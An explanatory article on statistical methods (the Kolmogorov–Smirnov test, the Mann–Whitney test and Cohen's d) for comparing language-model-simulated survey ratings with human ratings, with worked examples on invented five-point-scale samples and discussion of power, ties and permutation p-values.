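# Comparing simulated and human scores: what the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Mann–Whitney test and Cohen's d each detect, and where they disagree

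## What is compared when simulated scores are set beside human scores?

Language models can fill in questionnaires. A researcher describes a person to the model, shows it a question with its answer options, and records the reply as though a respondent had given it. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a *simulated sample*, a set of scores from a language model that usually answers as if it were a person or a given kind of person. Researchers then compare these scores with scores from real people, commonly using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Mann–Whitney test or Cohen's d. These measures detect different kinds of difference, so the same two samples can look alike on one and far apart on another.

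The practice spread because real respondents cost money and take time. Survey researchers use simulators to pretest questionnaires, to fill in subgroups with too few respondents and sometimes to replace a survey, according to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists give models their scales. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), for instance, instructs the model to answer each item as a typical human would. Companies have tried simulating product ratings. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play shoppers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy personal care products.

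Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, found little consensus among researchers on what would show simulated answers to be valid. Researchers also cannot assume that current models answer as people do. Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 961 questions from older surveys. They expressed each model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would, on average, estimate the public's views equally well. The models' accuracy was equivalent to that of between 6 and 23 people. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49.

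### A human sample and three simulated ones

In an invented example, the *reference human sample* is 200 people who rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Twenty choose 1, forty choose 2, eighty choose 3, forty choose 4 and twenty choose 5.

A 1-to-5 agreement scale is an *ordinal rating scale*. Its answers have a meaningful order, since 4 expresses more agreement than 3, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The *score distribution* is the share of respondents giving each possible score, for example 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent. The *cumulative distribution* gives, for each score, the share of respondents at or below it, which in this example is 10, 30, 70, 90 and 100 percent.

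The *mean* adds up all the ratings and divides by the number of people, which gives 600/200 = 3. The *median* is the score in the middle when all 200 stand in order, also 3. The *standard deviation* measures how far the scores lie from their mean. Its calculation takes each person's distance from the mean, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

√[(20 × 4 + 40 × 1 + 80 × 0 + 40 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 200] = √1.2 ≈ 1.10

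When the data are a sample, many textbooks calculate the standard deviation by dividing by 199 instead of 200. With groups of this size, the choice makes no difference to two decimals. Both the mean and the standard deviation treat the steps of the scale as equal, which the median and the cumulative distribution do not.

Three invented simulated samples, also of 200, go beside the human one.

- **Sample A is narrower.** Twenty simulated people choose 2, 160 choose 3 and twenty choose 4. Nobody uses either end of the scale.
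- **Sample B is slightly higher.** The counts from 1 to 5 are 12, 32, 80, 48 and 28. Compared with the humans, eight fewer people choose 1, eight fewer choose 2, eight more choose 4 and eight more choose 5.
- **Sample C is both narrower and higher.** Half of the simulated people choose 3 and the other half choose 4.

| Sample | Share at 1 | 2 or below | 3 or below | 4 or below | 5 or below | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
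|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3 | 1.10 |
| A | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 3 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

In the cumulative columns, a lower number means higher ratings, because fewer ratings fall at or below that score. B's shares are below the human shares at every score from 1 to 4. A's shares start below the human shares and end above them because A's ratings are less spread out than the human ones.

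Sample A simplifies a pattern found in actual simulated scores. When Maier and colleagues prompted their two models directly for a number, the output was mostly 3 and almost never 1 or 5, although most of the real shoppers had answered 4 or 5.

### Four things that "the scores match" can mean

A researcher who reports that simulated scores match human ones may be claiming that the two groups have the same average, the same spread or the same distribution shape, or that neither group tends to score higher. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish the first two as "location" and "dispersion". In their scheme, a sample that matches on location for a question supports a claim about the population's average on that question, but not about its variation.

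Sample A has exactly the same mean and median as the human sample, but 40 of the 200 humans chose 1 or 5 and no one in A did. A company using A to estimate how many customers would flatly reject a product would get zero, when the human figure is one in ten. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, found a milder version of this problem with GPT-4.1 on 22 new questions in a Baltimore survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of the predicted means fell within about 0.06 of the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than the residents' did.

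Two samples can have similar spreads but different means. Sample B has nearly the same standard deviation as the human sample, 1.07 against 1.10, but its mean is 0.24 higher. The spreads can also match exactly while the means differ by much more. Suppose 50 people choose 1, 100 choose 2 and 50 choose 3, while in a second group 50 choose 3, 100 choose 4 and 50 choose 5. Both standard deviations are 0.71, but the means are 2 and 4. The wording of the request also affects spread. A researcher who tells a model to answer as a typical human would is asking for the centre of the distribution, so there is little reason to expect the replies to vary as a population's do.

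*Same shape.* The shape of a set of scores is its pattern apart from its centre and spread, such as whether it has one hump or two and whether one tail is longer than the other. Shapes can be compared exactly by subtracting each group's mean from its scores, dividing by its standard deviation and comparing the results. The two groups in the last example have identical shapes and different averages. Groups can also have the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. If ten simulated people choose 1, eighty choose 2, twenty choose 3, eighty choose 4 and ten choose 5, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.10, just as in the reference human sample. But the human scores gather in the middle, while most of the simulated scores are 2 or 4.

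Simulated scores can come close to the human mean and variance and still be distributed differently. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, had answered a five-point question on whether vaccines are safe. Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.05 of a point of the human mean, and the variance of its answers (the square of the standard deviation) was 91 percent of the human figure. But it put 63 percent of the respondents into a single category, and it predicted the neutral answer for 1 percent of them when 26 percent had given it. The other two models' errors were more obvious. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent agreed that vaccines are safe, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted eight times as many people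 disagreeing as actually did.

*Neither group tends to score higher.* The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a randomly drawn simulated score is higher than a randomly drawn human score, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. Sample A has that value against the humans because both distributions are symmetrical around 3, even though its spread is less than half of theirs.

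The probability of superiority can also be 0.50 when the means differ. Suppose 80 simulated people choose 1 and 120 choose 4. A simulated 4 is higher than the 70 percent of human scores at 3 or below and ties with the 20 percent at 4. Counting ties as half, this gives 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. A simulated 1 can only tie, with 10 percent of the human scores, which gives 0.05. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50, although the simulated mean is 2.8 and the human mean is 3. The means can also be equal when the probability is not 0.50. If 50 simulated people choose 1, 50 choose 3 and 100 choose 4, the simulated mean is 3, but the probability of superiority is 0.54.

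If the simulated and human scores have exactly the same average, spread and shape, their distributions are identical, so neither group tends to score higher. Otherwise, a researcher has to say which of four claims the data support: that the averages match, that the spreads match, that the shapes match, or that neither group tends to score higher.

All four claims concern groups, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Mann–Whitney test and Cohen's d all ignore who gave which answer. Shuffling sample B's answers among its 200 simulated people would leave every number in the table unchanged, even if the simulated version of each person now gave an answer that the real person never would. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) separates studies that score each simulated person against a real counterpart from studies that compare answer distributions question by question.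 Success on one does not imply success on the other. In Huang and Lee's work, rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 closer to individual respondents' answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety, by a measure of agreement, but moved its overall distribution further from the human one.

### Two tests and an effect size

Two samples of real people would not match perfectly either. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) used a second human sample as its benchmark. On a measure of how similar two distributions are, with samples of 100, the second human sample scored 0.99, and no language model scored above 0.90, including MiniMax M2.7, the best model overall. Some gap is therefore normal, and researchers need a way to tell whether chance would often produce a gap as large as the one they observe.

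A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that there is no difference of some specified kind. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) tested the null hypothesis that human answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to a question come from the same distribution. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, so the study is of interest here for its method. The study used a *permutation test*, which pools all the answers to a question, randomly reassigns them to a "human" group and a "model" group of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the groups. Repeating this many times shows what differences arise when the labels are random.

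The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In a permutation test, it is the share of random reassignments of scores to the two groups that produce such a difference. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size of a difference. *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (Retraction Watch, 2016) lists the second point among six principles from the American Statistical Association.

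*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real difference of a given size exists. It grows with the number of scores. If two populations differed as the human sample and sample B do, by 0.24 of a point on average, a test of the means would usually miss the difference with 20 people in each group and almost never miss it with 2,000. Simulated people cost next to nothing, so a researcher can make the simulated group almost any size.

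Sometimes the simulated scores have no sample size. Bang and colleagues asked most of their models to state directly what percentage of the public would choose each option. Such percentages are enough to compute a difference in means, but the usual two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests also need the number of scores on each side.

An *effect size* measures how large a difference is. Collecting more scores does not in itself make it larger. The difference of 0.24 points on the rating scale between the means of B and the human sample is already an effect size.

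The three measures answer these questions:

- **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:** do the two score distributions differ anywhere, judging by D, the largest vertical gap between their cumulative distributions?
- **Mann–Whitney test:** does a score drawn from one group tend to be higher than a score drawn from the other?
- **Cohen's d:** how far apart are the two means, in units of the groups' combined spread?

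The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests produce p-values, while Cohen's d is an effect size with no rejection threshold, so a p-value of 0.03 and a d of 0.2 answer different questions. Each test is also based on a quantity that describes the size of the difference, which researchers can report on its own. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, that quantity is D. For the Mann–Whitney test, Conroy (2012), in *What hypotheses do "nonparametric" two-group tests actually test?*, recommends the test statistic as an effect size, particularly for ordinal scales.

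## What does the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detect?

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any kind of difference between two distributions, provided that the difference is large enough for the number of scores. It compares the cumulative distributions. At each score, the researcher subtracts the share of simulated people at or below that score from the share of humans at or below it, and then keeps the largest gap, whichever way it points. With F for the human cumulative distribution and G for the simulated one:

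D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, where x runs over all the scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is 0 when the two samples have identical distributions and 1 when every score in one group lies below every score in the other.

Ten percent of humans and none of sample A, the narrow one, choose 1, a gap of 0.10. The shares at 2 or below are 0.30 for humans and 0.10 for A, a gap of 0.20. At 3 or below they are 0.70 and 0.90, again a gap of 0.20, and at 4 or below they are 0.90 and 1.00, a gap of 0.10. The gap at 5 is always zero because every score is 5 or below. D is the largest gap, 0.20.

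### From D to a p-value

Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the test in 1933, and Nikolai Smirnov published a table for calculating its p-values in 1948, according to *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025). Kolmogorov's version compares one sample with a distribution that the researcher specifies in advance. The null hypothesis of the two-sample version is that both samples come from the same, unspecified distribution.

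If no two scores are equal, D depends only on the order of the group labels when all the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Under the null hypothesis every order is equally likely, so the p-value can be found by counting. With two humans and two simulated people there are six orders. In two of them, one group's scores are both lower than the other's, and D is 1. In the other four, D is 0.5. The p-value for D = 1 is 2/6, or 0.33, so samples this small can never give a significant result.

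For larger groups, Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values…*, describes each order as a walk across a grid, with a step to the right for a score from one group and a step up for a score from the other. D is the furthest that the walk strays from the diagonal, and the p-value is the share of all walks that stray at least that far. A computer can count them score by score. Smirnov's formula gives an approximation for large samples. With n human and m simulated scores,

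p ≈ 2(e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …), where λ = D × √(nm/(n+m))

Only the first term matters when p is small. Setting 2e^(−2λ²) equal to 0.05 gives λ = √(½ ln 40) ≈ 1.36. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level when

D > 1.36 × √((n+m)/(nm))

For two groups of 200, the square root is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.136. Sample A's D of 0.20 exceeds this. Its λ is 0.20 × 10 = 2, so p is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007.

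The approximation is poor for small groups. Viehmann reports that J. L. Hodges checked it in the 1950s for a group of 12 against groups of 13 to 18 and called it "highly inaccurate". Small samples also limit which p-values are possible. For two groups of 50 scores with no ties, *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Bubeliny, 2011) gives a p-value of 0.068 for D = 0.26 and 0.039 for D = 0.28. D cannot fall between these values, so a test at the 5 percent level has an actual level of 3.9 percent.

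### Location, spread and shape

If two distributions differ, their cumulative distributions differ at some score, so D is above zero whether the cause is a higher average, a narrower spread or an extra hump. The table gives the gaps for the three simulated samples and for the two-humped sample from the previous section, in which 10, 80, 20, 80 and 10 simulated people choose scores 1 to 5, respectively. A plus sign means the human share is larger. The p-values come from Smirnov's formula.

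| Sample | Gap at 1 | At 2 or below | At 3 or below | At 4 or below | D | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrower) | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0007 |
| B (slightly higher) | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| C (narrower and higher) | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00000003 |
| Two-humped | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The two-humped sample has the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores, yet the test still rejects the null hypothesis. D alone does not show why, but the signs of the gaps help. In B every gap is positive, as happens when one group simply scores higher. In A the sign changes once, in the middle, because the simulated scores bunch around the centre. In the two-humped sample it changes three times. A researcher who reports D should also look at the gaps or plot the two cumulative distributions.

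*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compared language models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, handles the ambiguity by adding two tests to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Brown–Forsythe test compares the spread of the two groups, and the Brunner–Munzel test tests whether one group tends to score higher. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, reports D for each question together with the *SD ratio*, the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one. It includes the ratio because the most common failure of language models in this role is to use a narrower range of the scale than people do. For sample A, the SD ratio is 0.41.

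D uses only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Relabelling the five answers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would leave it unchanged, which suits an ordinal scale. But if every human chose 1, D would be 1 whether the simulated people all chose 2 or all chose 5. The Wasserstein distance, which adds up the gaps along the scale, does separate the two cases. D is harder to apply when some answers have no order. Hong and colleagues' prompts to GPT-3.5-Turbo offered "Refused" as a last option after a scale from "Very safe" to "Not at all safe", and a refusal has no natural place on that scale. Carruth, Tygert and Ward (2018), in *A comparison of the discrete Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Euclidean distance*, recommend D for ordered categories and a different measure for unordered ones, because D changes with the order the researcher chooses.

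Their paper also describes a weakness that affects ordered scales. D adds up shares from the bottom of the scale, so differences in the same direction accumulate over neighbouring scores, while differences in alternating directions tend to cancel. In the two-humped sample, 10 percent choose 3, compared with 40 percent of humans, a difference of 0.30 in a single category. The surplus at 2 offsets much of this difference, so D is only 0.15.

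### The price in power

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to every kind of difference between two distributions, so it has less power against any one kind than a test built for it. This is partly because its threshold for significance is higher. Suppose a researcher had decided in advance to compare only the share of people at or below the middle of the scale. With 200 people in each group, chance alone gives the gap between the two groups' shares a standard deviation of 0.05, so a gap of about 0.098 would be significant. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap anywhere on the scale, and the largest of many chance gaps tends to be bigger than one chosen beforehand, so its threshold is 0.136.

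D also discards the rest of the evidence. All four of sample B's gaps point the same way, as a shift would produce, but D reflects only the largest. The Mann–Whitney test combines information from the whole scale, so it usually does better when one group is simply shifted.

Simulations support this, though the advantage is modest and disappears when the groups differ in other ways. *Monte Carlo study of two nonparametric statistics*, a dissertation at Oklahoma State University, compared the two tests under 1,380 conditions, running each 20,000 times. The conditions combined 15 population distributions, 12 pairs of sample sizes and 7 ratios of standard deviations. With small groups of equal size, the Mann–Whitney test had slightly more power. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had more power when the populations' variances differed. In large samples, it also had more power when the populations differed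 enough in skewness (the lopsidedness of a distribution) or kurtosis (the weight of its tails).

Özçomak, Kartal and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of the Powers of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Two-Sample Test…*, found a less consistent pattern in very small groups. With groups of 10 and 20, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was more powerful in every setting they tried except one, where the first group had 20 scores and the ratio of standard deviations was 1/2. With groups of 5 and 20, which test was more powerful depended on which group had the larger spread and by how much. Groups this small are rare in survey simulation, so the dissertation's results are the better guide.

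The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect some differences that the Mann–Whitney test does not reliably detect, however large the samples are. *The robusTest package* (2022) simulated two different distributions for which the median difference between a score from one and a score from the other was zero. The Mann–Whitney test rejected the null hypothesis in about 17 percent of runs, and its rejection rate does not approach 100 percent as the samples grow. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected it in every run once one group had at least 30 scores and the other at least 90.

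The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a difference in spread, but it is weak at doing so. Suppose the scores are bell-shaped on a continuous scale, with equal means and 200 people in each group. If the simulated standard deviation is half the human one, the largest gap between the two populations is 0.16, above the threshold. If it is 70 percent of the human one, the largest gap is 0.085 and the test will usually miss the difference. A standard test of the ratio of two variances, applied to samples with exactly that ratio of standard deviations, would give a p-value below 0.00001. *A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples* (2018) compared several tests on differences of this kind and advises against using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for them.

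Other tests for any kind of difference also tend to outperform the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In simulations for *Combining Stochastic Tendency and Distribution Overlap Towards Improved Nonparametric Effect Measures* (2023), it was the most conservative of the tests compared, rejecting the null hypothesis least often whether or not that hypothesis was true. Neuhaeuser, Welz and Ruxton (2017), in *Statistical tests for the comparison of two samples*, compared it with three newer tests on continuous and discrete data. All three controlled the false positive rate as well as it did and had more power. They argue that researchers should routinely replace it with one of two of these, a modified Baumgartner test or a test by Zhang. The main reason to keep it in studies of simulated scores is D, which is easy to read off two cumulative distributions and to convert into other summaries. Maier and colleagues,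 for example, subtract D from 1 to get a similarity score.

### Why missing extremes go unnoticed

A simulated sample is most likely to fall short at the extremes of the scale, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is least sensitive. Suppose that 200 humans choose the answers 1 to 5 with counts of 10, 50, 80, 40 and 20, and 200 simulated people choose them with counts of 0, 60, 80, 40 and 20. The largest gap is 0.05, far below the threshold of 0.136, and Smirnov's formula gives p = 0.96. But Fisher's exact test on the number of people choosing 1 gives p ≈ 0.002. That test calculates how often chance would divide the ten people who chose 1 so unevenly between the two groups.

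This happens because chance gaps are larger in the middle of the distribution than at the ends. If a share t of people in both populations is at or below some score, the gap at that score has a standard deviation of √(t(1−t)(n+m)/(nm)). With 200 people in each group, this is 0.05 in the middle, where t is 0.5, and 0.016 where t is 0.025, the average share at a score of 1 in this example. A gap of 0.05 is therefore ordinary in the middle, but at a score of 1 it is more than three standard deviations from zero. The test applies the same threshold of 0.136 at every score, which is almost nine standard deviations at a score of 1.

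The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is less sensitive to differences in the tails of a distribution than in the middle. *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) describes this through the chance that the test rejects a true null hypothesis because of the value at one particular position in the ordered sample. As the sample grows, this chance shrinks to zero at the ends but not in the central range. *A Tail Sensitive Test for Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2012) proposes a version that gives the tails more weight.

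The test can also miss a larger omission. If a simulation moves every human 1 to a 2 and every human 5 to a 4, its counts are 0, 60, 80, 60 and 0. One human in five gave an extreme answer and no simulated person did, yet the gaps are only 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.10, so D is 0.10 and p is 0.27. Sample A also has no 1s or 5s, but it fails the test only because the gaps at 2 and 3 reach 0.20. A researcher who cares about strong opinions should plan, before seeing the data, to compare the end categories directly.

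### Ties

The calculations so far use Smirnov's formula, which assumes that scores are continuous, so no two are equal. Ratings from 1 to 5 violate this assumption badly, because 400 people share five scores. The formula allows the largest gap to fall anywhere along the ordered list of 400, but on a five-point scale a gap can occur in only four places. Chance therefore produces smaller values of D than the formula assumes, and the resulting p-values are too large.

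If two groups of 200 both came from a population that answers like the reference human sample, D would exceed 0.136 in roughly 0.5 percent of comparisons instead of 5 percent. With a false alarm rate this low, the test would also miss real differences that the data are sufficient to detect.

A permutation test, which recalculates D after each shuffle of the group labels, removes the problem because the shuffled data contain the same ties as the real data. Reinhart, Ventura and Athey (2015), in *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests*, had the same problem with gamma-ray energies that their detector sorted into bins. They recommend at least 1,000 shuffles and count those whose D is larger than the real one. On a five-point scale, many shuffles give exactly the same D as the real data, and the researcher has to count those too. *The power of visualizing distributional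 differences* (2024) also ranks the real D among the shuffled ones, so the smallest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000. Researchers who need smaller p-values, for instance because they are testing hundreds of questions, need more shuffles.

If Sample B and the human sample each had 500 people in the same proportions as before, D would still be 0.08 and the threshold would be 0.086. The standard formula would give p ≈ 0.08, which most researchers would report as no significant difference. Permutation would give about 0.014, or about 0.009 if shuffles whose D exactly equals the real one were left out. With the original 200 in each group, the formula gives 0.54 and permutation gives about 0.2, so both lead to the same conclusion. At that size, permutation lowers Sample A's p-value from 0.0007 to about one in a million.

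The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test remains insensitive at the extremes of the scale even when its p-value is computed by permutation. When 10 humans and no simulated people choose 1, the gap there is 0.05, but more than half of all shuffles produce a gap at least that large somewhere, usually in the middle of the scale. The simulation with no responses in either end category gets a permutation p-value of about 0.07.

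Reinhart and colleagues measured the bias in their own case by repeatedly drawing samples from a single spectrum, so that any difference was due to chance. In 10,000 runs, 5 percent of the standard p-values fell below 0.067. Using 0.067 as the cut-off gave almost the same power as the permutation test, and they kept the standard test because it was much faster. But their detector had 4,096 bins, and a correction that small is far too small for five. For two groups of 200 who answer like the reference human sample, the smallest D that a permutation test rejects at the 5 percent level is 0.11, for which the standard formula gives a p-value of 0.18. A permutation test also runs quickly on this little data, so there is little reason not to use it. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) adds theoretical support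 by giving finite-sample guarantees on the power of permutation tests of this kind.

Whether a researcher gets the right p-value by default depends on the software. In Python, SciPy's *ks_2samp* assumes that both samples come from continuous distributions. It attempts an "exact" p-value when both groups have fewer than 10,000 scores, but the documentation mentions no adjustment for ties. The R Project's manual page *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests* describes an exact calculation that does allow for ties. By default, R uses it only if the product of the two group sizes is less than 10,000. For larger samples, such as two groups of 200, R uses the large-sample formula unless the user asks for a simulated p-value. *Package 'KSgeneral'*, by Dimitrova, Jia and colleagues, provides an R function that calculates exact p-values with ties for large groups as well, and can weight the gaps differently along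 the scale.

Hong and colleagues used both approaches to compare GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers with people's on 498 contentious survey questions, separately for each demographic group. For the permutation test they used a statistic modelled on the chi-squared test, which adds up the differences category by category and ignores the order of the categories. For D they used the standard threshold. Both approaches rejected the null hypothesis for most questions. On questions where people largely agreed, the permutation test rejected it for about 35% of demographic groups and D for about 20%. On the most divisive questions, both rejected it for close to 100% of groups.

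The lower figure for D is consistent with an overly strict threshold but doesn't prove one, since the statistics also differ and no one has published the permutation p-values for D on these data. Even if the test rejects too rarely, it still rejects most of the time, which leaves little doubt about the difference between simulated and human scores. However, readers could mistake the questions where D fell short of the threshold for successes of the simulation.

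### Groups of different sizes

Human and simulated samples often differ in size. The formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold accounts for this, and unequal sizes do not raise the false positive rate. In the Oklahoma State dissertation, the test had a lower false positive rate than the Mann–Whitney test when the groups were unequal in size.

Statisticians call a test *unbiased* if it rejects the null hypothesis at least as often when the distributions differ as when they are the same. Bubeliny proved that the two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not always unbiased when the groups differ in size. At some significance levels, a simulated distribution can differ from the human one and still be rejected less often than a perfect match would be.

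The proof starts from a significance level so strict that the test rejects only when D is 1, that is, when the two samples do not overlap at all. Bubeliny writes down the probability of this event and looks for the simulated distribution that makes it smallest. With equal groups the answer is the human distribution itself, as one would hope. With n humans and m simulated people it is a distribution G that satisfies

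G/(1−G) = (F/(1−F))^((n−1)/(m−1))

With 101 humans and 51 simulated people, for example, the exponent is 2. Where the human cumulative share is 0.25, the simulated share is 0.10, and where the human share is 0.75, the simulated share is 0.90, so the simulated scores are less spread out than the human ones. If the simulated group is larger, the exponent is below 1 and the distribution that is hardest for the test to detect is wider than the human one. Since simulated scores usually vary too little, the bias would favour the simulation mainly when the simulated group is smaller.

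The significance level in the proof is only 0.0000057 for groups of 10 and 11, and it falls quickly as the groups grow. Bubeliny therefore simulated the test at the 5 percent level, with 10 to 100 scores in one group and 11 to 101 in the other, running each combination 10,000 times. In every combination, the test rejected the least favourable distribution more often than an identical one. The theory covers only continuous scores. Bubeliny leaves open what happens at levels between those in the proof and 5 percent, such as the 0.0001 that a researcher might use to correct for testing 500 questions.

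At the usual 5 percent level, then, unequal groups are no reason to avoid the test. A researcher can use all the human and simulated scores without making the groups the same size. With 200 human scores, increasing the number of simulated scores from 200 to 2,000 lowers the threshold for D from 0.136 to 0.101, but adding more cannot lower it below 0.096.

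## What does the Mann–Whitney test detect?

The Mann–Whitney test detects whether scores in one group tend to be higher than scores in the other. It detects the difference between the human sample and sample B, whose scores are slightly higher, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test missed. Frank Wilcoxon published a version based on ranks in 1945, and Mann and Whitney defined the equivalent statistic U two years later, according to Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*. Papers and software therefore also call it the Wilcoxon rank-sum test or the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test.

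### Counting pairs

The Mann–Whitney test compares every simulated person's score with every human's, which gives nm pairs for n humans and m simulated people. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test as the default*, describes the comparison as a contest in which the higher score in each pair wins a point for its group and a tie gives each group half a point. U is the number of points the simulated group wins.

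In the comparison of sample B with the human sample, a simulated person who chose 4 scores higher than the 140 humans who chose 3 or below and ties with the 40 who chose 4, which gives 140 + 20 = 160 points.

| Score | Simulated people | Humans below | Humans tied | Points per simulated person | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 1,280 |
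| 3 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 48 | 140 | 40 | 160 | 7,680 |
| 5 | 28 | 180 | 20 | 190 | 5,320 |

U is 22,400, and dividing it by the 40,000 pairs gives 0.56. This ratio, U/(nm), is the probability of superiority because a randomly drawn pair is equally likely to be any of the 40,000. The simulated person scores higher in 43 percent of pairs, the human scores higher in 31 percent, and 26 percent are ties. Some programs report U for the other group, which here is 17,600. The two values always add up to nm, so they describe the same result.

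The *rank-biserial correlation* rescales the probability of superiority to run from −1 to 1, with 0 when neither group tends to score higher:

rank-biserial correlation = 2 × U/(nm) − 1

The rank-biserial correlation for sample B is 0.12, which equals the 43 percent of pairs won minus the 31 percent lost. The tutorial *Mann-Whitney U Test* suggests treating 0.10 as small, 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. Cliff's delta is the same quantity, though some authors reverse its sign.

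Wilcoxon's version computes U from ranks. It sorts all 400 scores from lowest to highest, numbers them from 1 to 400, and gives tied scores the average of their positions. The 32 people who chose 1 occupy positions 1 to 32, so each gets rank 16.5. Sample B's ranks add up to 42,500. Subtracting m(m+1)/2, the smallest rank sum that 200 people could have, gives U = 22,400 again.

### From U to a p-value

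As with D, a permutation test could supply the p-value. Going through every possible shuffle of the 400 labels is out of the question. Karch puts the number at more than 9 × 10^58 for two groups of only 100. But U is approximately normal under shuffling, and its mean and variance have exact formulas. The mean is nm/2. With N = n + m, and t the number of people, from both groups together, who gave a particular score,

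variance of U = (nm/12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))]

The sum runs over the scores and is the correction for ties. For sample B and the humans, the values of t are 32, 72, 160, 88 and 48, and the sum divided by N(N − 1) is 33.2. The variance is therefore 3,333 × (401 − 33.2), or about 1,226,000, and the standard deviation is 1,107. Then

z = (22,400 − 20,000) / 1,107 ≈ 2.17

and p ≈ 0.03, where the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave about 0.2 even with permutation. Leaving out the correction for ties would raise the Mann–Whitney p-value to 0.038. The corrected variance is exactly the one that shuffling these 400 scores would produce, so heavy ties do not make the test too cautious, as they do with Smirnov's formula for D.

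The Mann–Whitney calculation assumes that the two groups are independent and that each simulated score is a separate draw. Matching scores one to one violates this assumption. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 300 conference submissions that human reviewers had also rated. They used the Mann–Whitney test to compare accepted papers with rejected ones, which are different papers. To compare a model's ratings with human ratings of the same papers, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences within pairs. A study that builds each simulated person from a particular respondent's profile needs a paired test for the same reason.

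### Why it is not a test of medians

Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, argues that the test responds to shape as well as location, though textbooks and software often describe it as a comparison of medians. For example, sample B has the same median as the human scores, 3, but the test still rejects at the 5 percent level.

A UCLA help page gives a small data set in which the Mann–Whitney test is significant even though the two groups have equal medians. In group 1, twenty people score −2, twenty score 0 and twenty score 5. In group 2, twenty score −1, twenty score 0 and twenty score 10. Both medians are 0, but z is −2.16 and p is 0.031. The middle scores are the same in both groups, but group 2's low scores are higher than group 1's low scores, and its high scores are higher than group 1's high scores. Group 2's probability of superiority is 0.61.

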